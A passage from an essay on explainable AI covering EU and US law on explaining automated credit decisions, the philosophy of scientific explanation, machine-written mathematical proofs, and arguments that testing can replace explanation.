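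The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It took the phrase from its Advocate General, the official who advises the judges. AlgoSoc (2024) reported that he had treated explanation as an inherent part of the right of access. The judges reasoned from the purpose of that right. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively, so Article 22 would protect them less well without an explanation. This reasoning is close to the moral argument from self-advocacy, and the ruling contradicts the main claim of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi.

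The explanation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It must therefore be faithful, which rules out the account that CK apparently received. The person must also be able to understand which of her data the system used. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The expert's list was therefore too technical to count as an explanation, though it might have been useful for checking one. A company can't refuse to explain because its calculations are complicated.

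For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. In other words, a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the law. The lender could write:

"We used your income and your address. At your address, we lend to people with an income of 50 or more. With your current income, we would have lent to you if your address had been outside P."

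"Your income was too low" would almost certainly fail the legal requirement, because it doesn't tell her that the lender used her address. It would be a more reasonable answer for an applicant with an income of 25 who lives elsewhere, because no change of address would have helped him. He could still ask which of his data the system had used.

The judgment is harder to apply to a network with hundreds of inputs. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* notes that post hoc methods only approximate such a system, so the only faithful description a lender has might be one that nobody can read. The judges didn't say what should happen then. But since complexity is no excuse, the natural inference is that the lender must use a simpler system or stop automating the decision.

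### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the company by generally denying people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that this general exclusion conflicts with the GDPR, because an authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

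This arrangement could meet the two requirements separately, by giving the applicant an account she can understand and letting an official with the formula and the other customers' scores check whether it is faithful. But the procedure begins when a company claims secrecy or somebody complains. CK had grounds for suspicion, because a person with a very good score doesn't expect a refusal. If a lender falsely tells an applicant that her credit history is too short, she has no such clue. The process is also slow. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years after the final judgment, the courts were still working out how to enforce it.

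### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance for consultation on how to apply these principles. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the authority wants organisations to provide both general and specific explanations. A general explanation should always be available, usually before any decision, for example in a privacy statement. A person can get a specific explanation by requesting access to her data or using her rights under Article 22. The specific explanation should cover the personal data that served as factors, the essential parts of the algorithm (such as the weight of each factor and the intermediate steps), and how the data led to the outcome. The organisation normally has one month to reply.

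Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought the GDPR provided something like the general explanation but lacked the specific one. The refused applicant would need both to compare her treatment with her colleague's.

The authority places systems on a spectrum. At one end are interpretable models, including a small regression model that predicts a house price as

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area,

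so each extra square metre adds exactly €5,000. Such a model is easy to explain because changes in the input have proportionate effects, always in the same direction, and few factors interact. The lender's rule isn't proportionate, since going from 49 to 50 matters in P and going from 48 to 49 doesn't, but its two conditions would still put it at this end.

Feature attribution or counterfactual explanations can make the larger models in the middle category partly transparent, but the authority cites a study that found no available technique explained a decision completely enough. It advises organisations to add further information where necessary. It thinks no adequate technique exists yet for the most opaque models, and that an organisation should establish whether it can explain such a model's decisions before using it. This goes further than the Court of Justice did in 2025, and it would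 make explanation a condition for choosing a system as well as a duty after a refusal.

The draft also rejects the idea that a large language model can meet the duty by explaining itself. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9, it may answer "3" and add that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. According to PPC Land, the authority objects that this describes the answer and not the system, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. The arithmetic justifies the answer equally well however the model reached it. A lender that used a language model to assess applications couldn't satisfy the Dutch authority by asking the model why it had refused someone and sending the applicant its reply.

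The draft follows an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too vague for an explanation. The draft also criticises the sentence "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers a plain statement that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest effect. That statement is easier to understand, but a letter that said only this could have the same fault as "Your income was too low". It works only as part of the fuller explanation that the authority describes elsewhere.

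The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop at a privacy conference that month, the authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year. Organisations should therefore treat the draft as the regulator's provisional view, and even a final version would not bind the courts. The authority also has to deal with limited public awareness, as nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents it surveyed didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

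### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap by giving affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can still apply when a loan officer is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

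The right covers the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and marking students. It doesn't cover point 2 of the annex, on critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a fully automated decision would rely mainly on the GDPR.

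The lender's original rule may not fall under the Act, because the Act isn't meant for software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the lender replaced the rule with a trained network and had an officer approve each refusal, Article 86 could apply. The officer would then have to explain what the network had contributed as well as why he agreed with it. If he said only "Your income was too low", he would leave out both the network and the address, which is surely a main element if it changed the result. The word "clear" means that the explanation must be comprehensible. The Act has no phrase like "actually applied", but a false account of the system's role would not explain that role, so it is reasonable to read a requirement of faithfulness into Article 86 too.

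The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules, including those for Annex III systems. In July 2026 the European Union amended it through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main duties for those systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it doesn't affect Article 86, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act still became generally applicable on that date.

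The right therefore already exists formally, but Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system meets the description in Article 86 until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. An applicant could reply that legislators expressly postponed the duties of developers and users, but not her right. The lender's argument seems stronger because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, but the amended text doesn't settle the matter.

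The European Union also kept an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. If this exemption covers Article 86, a lender that introduces a network in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

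### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is simpler and applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The creditor can't just write that she didn't meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score.

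The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. A creditor may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would struggle to see how it relates to creditworthiness. "Your income was too low" would therefore also fail in the United States because it omits the postcode, even though insufficient income is among the standard reasons on the regulators' sample form.

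Regulation B sets a lower standard for comprehensibility. Its commentary lets a creditor name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the creditor can write "length of residence" instead of "you have lived there too briefly". The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A letter that read "Income; place of residence" would probably comply, but the applicant wouldn't learn that an income of 50 would have been enough.

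A creditor that uses a scoring system with many factors has to choose which were the principal ones. The commentary allows several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The choice of method can change which factors count as principal, as in these invented figures.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
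|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| Address | 10 | 25 | 30 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant fell short by 5 points on income and 15 on address, so her address comes first. Compared with everyone, she fell short by 30 points on income and 20 on address, so her income comes first. With only two factors, the creditor would list both. But if there were thirty factors and the creditor listed only four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine whether she learned that her address counted against her. Both lists would accurately reflect the score, but they answer different contrastive questions, and the creditor need not tell her in the letter which one it was answering.

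California regulations on automated decision-making technology will add a broader right from January 2027. When a business uses this technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in a significant decision, a consumer can ask for its purpose, the outcome, and enough about its logic to understand how it processed her data to produce its output. This right is closer to the GDPR than to Regulation B because it covers the process as well as the reasons, and the explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants will still depend on Regulation B. Job applicants and tenants are likely to benefit more.

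### What different letters would achieve

The table compares several letters to the applicant who earns 40 and lives in P. The Article 86 column assumes that the lender uses a high-risk AI system and that the right is in effect.

| Letter | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your credit history is too short" | Fails: false | Fails: false | Fails: false |
| "Your income was too low" | Fails: omits her address | Fails: omits her address and the system's role | Fails: omits a principal reason |
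| "Income; place of residence" | Probably fails: doesn't explain how they mattered | Probably fails for the same reason | Probably passes |
| A network's complete weights | Fails: unintelligible | Fails: unclear | Fails: gives no specific reasons |
| Both factors, with the income required in P and elsewhere | Probably passes | Passes if it also describes the system's role | Passes |

Even the last letter doesn't explain why the lender thinks her postcode should count. Under the European guidelines that the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on, a lender should disclose the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used in it, so it can apparently disclose only the criteria. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to defend each factor either. These rules mostly entitle people to learn what caused a decision. Anyone who wants the lender to justify its policy has to look to other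 law, such as discrimination law.

The causes can still provide evidence for such a challenge. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft describes a Finnish man whose loan application an automated system rejected. He asked for an explanation and discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

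## Explanation in scientific practice

Advocates of explainable AI often point to science to show that accurate prediction isn't enough, because scientists also want to know why things happen. Sceptics answer that scientists accomplish a lot with tools and results they don't understand. Both sides can cite recent cases in which opaque neural networks predict the shapes of proteins or write mathematical proofs.

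### The sense of understanding and the ability to use a theory

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that scientists should give no weight to the feeling that an explanation has made something clear, because that feeling is unreliable. He traced much of it to people's overconfidence in their own judgement and their tendency, once they know how something turned out, to think they could have predicted it. Doctors who blamed fevers on an imbalance of four bodily fluids presumably felt that they understood the illness, although their theory was false. For Trout, a good explanation describes the causes accurately, whether or not it produces a feeling of understanding. Liquin and Lombrozo's later finding that a random label can make an explanation more satisfying supports his view.

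Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, replied that understanding also involves a skill. A theory of gases doesn't by itself explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Someone has to choose which simplifications to make and see which parts of the theory matter. De Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if its qualities help them use it in this way. One sign is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heat makes them move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure must rise. Intelligibility also depends on the scientist. Many of Newton's contemporaries found a force that acts across empty space unintelligible, but later physicists worked with it comfortably.

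The two views are compatible, because the feeling can be unreliable even if the skill is indispensable. But De Regt's argument is about people who build explanations from theories. A trained network can predict without anyone having that skill, so his argument doesn't show that successful prediction needs an intelligible theory. It also leaves open how much scientists can understand with the help of a model they can't follow.

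### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that how much people can understand with a model is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of household occupy a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if every household would accept being in a local minority, the grid usually ends up divided into separate blocks.

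A person can learn from a simulation of segregation without reading its code, since any program that follows the same rules would work as well. But she learns only how segregation could arise. To find out why a particular city is segregated, she needs evidence that its residents choose homes by roughly those rules, which she can't get from the code.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, agree that models need such evidence but doubt that it is enough. They cite AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, so plenty of good evidence links it to real proteins. Yet it doesn't provide a mechanism for how the chain folds. Boge and Mosig quote the science writer Philip Ball, who thought the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it".

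Boge and Mosig discuss a reading of Sullivan by Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who distinguish understanding a subject in general from understanding why something happens. Biologists who study AlphaFold2's predictions may understand proteins better in general because they learn what shapes proteins take, but they don't learn why a given chain takes its shape. Sullivan's claim is therefore plausible for general understanding but much less so for explanations.

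Scientists can sometimes find out what a network has learned without learning how it works. Particle physicists had networks that distinguished the signals they were looking for from background events. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved performance, but removing the information about these quantities ruined it. The networks had apparently been working out the quantities from the raw data. The physicists learned which information mattered, but not how the networks stored or used it.

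### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it

Eamon Duede, another philosopher of science, argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that philosophers had worried too much about opacity because they had overlooked how scientists use networks. He drew on an old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists could test the proposed structure without explaining why he had dreamed of it. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, and researchers then support it in some other way, the network's opacity does no harm.

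A predicted protein structure can serve as a guess to be tested or as evidence. Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, which is much easier with a good first guess. If AlphaFold2 supplies the guess, they can check it against the X-ray data. But a chemist who designs a drug to fit an unconfirmed structure is using the prediction as evidence, so she needs a reason to believe it.

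She may still not need to know how the network works. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, cites Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's argument that extensive testing can justify trust in an opaque system. He also cites an earlier point by Duede that scientists may want to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they judge its reliability. Knowing this matters most when the protein is unlike those in the tests, as when D'Amour and colleagues applied their retinal models to images from a new camera.

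Explaining a model can also help scientists find a hypothesis. In 2021, mathematicians working with Google DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. Feature attribution suggested that the predictions depended mostly on three of the geometric properties. The mathematicians formed a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version, which holds whether or not the attribution scores were faithful.

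### What scientists want from an explained model

Boge asks why anyone would want to explain a model that already works. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In Mayr's example, a warbler flew south on 25 August. The proximate cause was the arrival of cold air, and the ultimate cause was the scarcity of food in winter. Similarly, the proximate aim of explaining a model is to make some aspect of it clear to someone, while the ultimate aim depends on where people use the model.

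In medicine, the ultimate aim of an explanation may be to save lives. Attendees at one conference had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing them and a robot surgeon with a 2% chance. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and all but one chose the human. An explanation that persuaded them to accept the robot would have served its purpose even if none of them cared how the robot worked. When a company uses AI to choose job applicants, the ultimate aim may instead be to establish who is responsible for a bad decision.

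In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena. He describes three ways in which a successful model might help:

- Scientists explain the model, discover its method and use that method themselves.
- They find out which variables it relies on, then build a separate model that matches its predictions and also explains them.
- They study its outputs directly, without explaining the model, which usually gives a weaker kind of understanding.

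On this view, a researcher who has mapped a network's workings may have learned nothing about proteins.

Not all scientists would say they aim at understanding. Some want a prediction or a clean dataset. Boge replies that these too are proximate aims, which scientists ultimately pursue in order to understand something. This reply makes his claim hard to refute, because almost any result might eventually help someone understand something.

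### Testing an explanation

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show what explanation adds to a remedy that works. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic version. In Woodward's terms, the discovery showed the limits within which the relationship between citrus fruit and health was invariant.

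Boge and Mosig argue that explanation methods can contribute to this kind of understanding if scientists combine them with background knowledge and test the result. Without a test, a heat map (a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's output) may just prompt an expert to invent a plausible story. They compare such stories to "just-so stories" in evolutionary biology, where someone determined to find a use for every trait can always think of one.

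A good test distinguishes an explanation from its rivals. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, one explanation was that living matter contained a vital force. He then saw lifeless particles jiggle in the same way, which the vital force couldn't explain. To make the idea precise, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E, which, leaving background knowledge implicit, is

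[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

It runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E.

In their first case, researchers trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue, and a heat map highlighted certain regions. The network might have been responding to cancerous cells or only to bright pixels. To find out which, the researchers stained the tissue with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours, and the results agreed with the heat map. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two hypotheses had been equally likely before the test, and that the chance of such a match was 90% if the network was detecting cancer and 20% if it was detecting brightness. The match would then raise the probability of the cancer hypothesis from 50% to about 82%. The explanatory power of the cancer hypothesis would be 0.76,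 compared with −0.66 for the brightness hypothesis.

Boge and Mosig acknowledge that this case taught researchers about the network, not about cancer. A second case did concern the disease. Some tumours have faults in the genes that repair copying errors in DNA, and doctors want to identify these tumours because the faults help predict whether immune therapy will work. A network that could recognise such tumours relied on areas rich in mucus. Biologists already knew of a causal link between mucus and these tumours, so the finding fitted the accepted mechanism but added nothing they could test.

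The third case is the most promising. Some drug molecules act on two targets in the body, which can be useful. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath trained models to distinguish them from molecules that act on one. They then used Shapley values, a form of feature attribution that scores each feature by the average change in the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other features. For one pair of targets, the features with the highest scores formed a caffeine structure. The models misclassified almost all the single-target molecules that contained this structure, which is further evidence that they relied on it.

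This suggested that caffeine causes the double action. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a study of different molecules in which caffeine derivatives acted on both targets. Boge and Mosig regard this as a successful test. The result is encouraging, but searching for supporting studies is a weaker test than running a new experiment. The single-target molecules also show that the caffeine structure isn't enough by itself to produce the double action. Boge and Mosig suggest stronger tests, such as altering the structure to see whether the double action disappears, or comparing large groups of molecules with and without the structure.

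### Can researchers trust an opaque model?

Scientists can't check everything they rely on, so they have to trust colleagues. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI undermines this trust. Suppose a researcher uses a network to classify a large body of data. Other scientists can rationally trust her only if she could explain, when asked, the criteria behind the classifications, some of which may involve value judgements. She can't do so if the network is opaque, and they can't trust the network instead, because software can't take responsibility. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science can rest on trust.

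In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to deposits in a brain scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her. If trust required full transparency, her colleagues couldn't trust her, and nobody could trust any scientist. Peters thinks explanation methods can give similar reasons for a network's outputs by showing which features mattered and whether they included, say, a patient's race.

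Koskinen answers that such methods don't let anyone check whether the individual classifications are acceptable. Peters accepts that no method is foolproof, but says developers can combine several. For example, they can mask a highlighted feature to see whether the output changes, and compare the results of different methods. He also thinks trust comes in degrees, so remaining uncertainty may lower it without destroying it.

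Peters's comparison with human minds is a good argument against demanding full transparency. His confidence in combined methods needs more support, because methods can agree and all be wrong. In Adebayo and colleagues' work, for instance, the attribution methods all partly highlighted a hospital tag that the network was ignoring. Masking the tag would have been a better check, because it tests the network directly. Human and network errors also differ in scale. One radiologist's hidden bias affects her own patients, and a second radiologist may not share it, but thousands of laboratories using the same network could all repeat the same error.

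### Proofs that nobody understands

A mathematical proof can settle whether a claim is true without any experiment, so it is easier to see what explanation adds. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof shows that the formula works for 1, and that whenever it works for one number, it also works for the next. Another proof starts with the list written forwards and the same list written backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two lists together add up to n(n + 1), and one list adds up to half of that. Both proofs are valid, but many people would say that only the second shows them where the formula comes from.

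Computers made this difference a practical matter in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer checked well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem made mathematical knowledge depend partly on experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admired a genius called Simon that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer was similar in form, though there was better evidence that computers were reliable.

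The American mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubt. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was. Later events support him. In 2005, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer could check in full, which dealt with most of the remaining worries about errors but made the theorem no easier to understand.

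Thurston also recalled that after he proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians soon left the field. He thought this was partly because his papers hadn't conveyed how he thought about the subject, and partly because people believed he would soon leave them nothing to prove.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool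 and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and that most took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because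 of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Formal checking would have caught the sign error, but it can't show whether a result is new or important, and it doesn't show which idea makes the proof work. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Tao shared a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that described OpenAI's release as a display of power, not scholarship. The group asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and to put human understanding first.

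Other mathematicians disagreed about how much understanding matters. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed that people learn a lot from attempting a problem. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. He declined to sign because some mathematicians, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to tell them their attitude was wrong.

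Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a sharper reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some proofs run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, Levent Doğan agreed with the medallists that knowing why a theorem holds matters, but noted that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they publish.

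Nguyen is right that mathematicians can build on a result without understanding its proof. But somebody usually understood each part of those long human proofs, and could answer questions about it or adapt the method. For a machine-written proof, there may be no such person until mathematicians have studied it. That study may well succeed, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops for it. Thurston's experience suggests it won't happen automatically, because people may leave a field once they think someone else will finish it.

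### From science to the loan applicant

The medallists asked for explanations of theorems, not of the model that proved them. They wouldn't learn why a theorem holds from a complete account of the network's weights, but they might from a well-written proof, even if the network that produced it was opaque. The same is true of protein folding. Scientific practice therefore supports AI that helps people explain the world, but only indirectly supports requiring AI systems themselves to be explainable. Researchers can often manage with an opaque model if they can check its results independently, though they may not learn why the results hold or when they will stop holding.

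The refused loan applicant is in a different position. If the lender uses a network to predict who will repay, nobody can check its prediction about her, because she never gets a loan to repay. She also wants the lender's decision explained, so the phenomenon to be explained is the system itself. Research on why some borrowers default wouldn't show whether her postcode had counted against her.

Boge and Mosig's demand for tests applies to her case, because an auditor could test the lender's explanation against competing ones by resubmitting her file with only the address changed.

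## The case against requiring explanations

Opponents of a general requirement to explain think that testing often makes explanations unnecessary. For example, an auditor can learn a lot by resubmitting an applicant's file, even without knowing how the lender's system works. Opponents also argue that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, so it is unfair to expect more of machines.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

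In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to make an influential version of the argument from testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies moods. Aristotle noticed that healers with experience and no theory often do better than people who know only theory. An experienced healer knows that chicken is good for his patients, while a theorist may know that lean meat is healthy without knowing that chicken is lean.

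London thinks people who expect experts to explain their decisions have fields like structural engineering in mind. An engineer can say why an arch will hold because she knows almost all the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, and their theories have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group.

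London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would have regulators approve each system only for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Researchers would first test it on data from several places and compare it with existing care in prospective trials.

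London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and his colleagues, who treated the low risk score for patients with asthma as a fault. He points out that the score was correct, since these patients did die less often under the care hospitals gave them. A hospital could have used the score to find patients who might benefit from more care than usual. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could do without intensive care. London is right about the mistake, but somebody has to notice the difference between these uses, and the researchers noticed because one of their models contained a readable rule about asthma.

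London's historical examples are also about explanations of disease, whereas explainable AI mostly explains systems. "The model gave her a low score because she has asthma" can be true even if nobody knows why asthma is associated with survival. The failure of the surgeons' theory is therefore a reason to worry about how doctors will use a faithful account of a model, but not a reason to doubt the account. London warns that doctors may be tempted to treat a readable model's associations as causes.

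### Other ways to meet the same aims

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Da Silva calls a similar worry "the argument from imprecision". He complains that the European right to "meaningful information" leaves unclear whether a company must use a simple model or may explain an opaque one afterwards. The Court of Justice has since clarified what an explanation must contain, but not whether the model itself must be simple.

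Krishnan's more important point is that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as having good grounds to believe an output or avoiding discrimination. We should therefore ask what would best achieve each aim. A good test record can provide grounds for belief, and an auditor can look for discrimination in the training data and in the pattern of results. The argument has to be judged separately for each aim. Like Taylor's proposal to evaluate outcomes, it works better for fairness than for the applicant who wants to know which fact in her file to dispute, because any method that identified that fact for her would be providing an explanation.

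Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque medical systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor may believe a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and the doctor's evidence that it is reliable could be of four kinds:

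- Its results match known solutions and experimental data.
- They survive changes to the model's assumptions, so they aren't just a product of those assumptions.
- Developers have a history of success with similar methods.
- Experts in the field have examined the system and endorse it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem of trust. If one program explains another, the doctor needs a reason to trust the explainer, and she can't inspect that program either. This warning is fair for heat maps but too broad, because some surrogate models are lists of three or four rules that she can read. She still doesn't know whether the rules match the original system, but an engineer can test that.

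Their view of transparency isn't entirely consistent. They say that reliabilism doesn't require it, yet later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. If they mean the second statement, they disagree with advocates of explainable AI mostly about how much weight to give explanations alongside tests.

### Where tests run out

A reliable system may become unreliable when conditions change, as some of the retinal models did when the camera changed. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new settings or doctors and machines from deciding well together.

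A reliabilist can answer that each hospital should run its own tests. That works if the change is visible and the results come quickly, but a lender may have to wait years to see whether its borrowers repay. Suppose its network has learned to favour people who work in car manufacturing, and the factories then start to close. The network would still do very well in tests on old loans. A manager who knew what it relied on could lower her confidence in it as soon as the first factory closed, rather than learning of the problem from repayment records after borrowers defaulted.

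Rare harms are hard to test for because testers need so many cases. If a system makes a disastrous error with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, n has to be about 3/p. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000 therefore need about 300,000 cases without a disastrous error. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a system that makes ten million decisions a year will make about 100 disastrous errors a year.

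Drug trials have the same weakness. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a certain reaction, the risk of that reaction could still be nearly one in 1,000. Regulators deal with this by monitoring drugs after approval, so some patients suffer the reaction before anyone knows about it. An explanation of one output wouldn't provide the probability of a rare failure. But an engineer who understands how a system works can often guess where it will fail and focus her tests there.

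The third difficulty is that people may disagree about what counts as good performance. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups say that they are putting safety first. Suppose that early treatment prevents an amount of harm b in a baby who would have become infected, and does an amount of harm h to one who wouldn't. If p is the probability of infection, treatment is worthwhile when

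p > h / (b + h).

Two doctors can disagree about whether to treat a baby with a 10% risk of infection, even if they agree completely about the algorithm's accuracy. A doctor who thinks an untreated infection is 20 times as bad as unnecessary antibiotics will treat the baby, because her threshold for treatment is about 5%. A colleague who thinks it is five times as bad will wait, because his threshold is about 17%. For this reason, Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability can justify believing a result but not, by itself, acting on it.

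In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focused on this gap between believing and acting. They found some of the argument convincing but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma listed whether reliability is enough for trust as one of their critics' common concerns.

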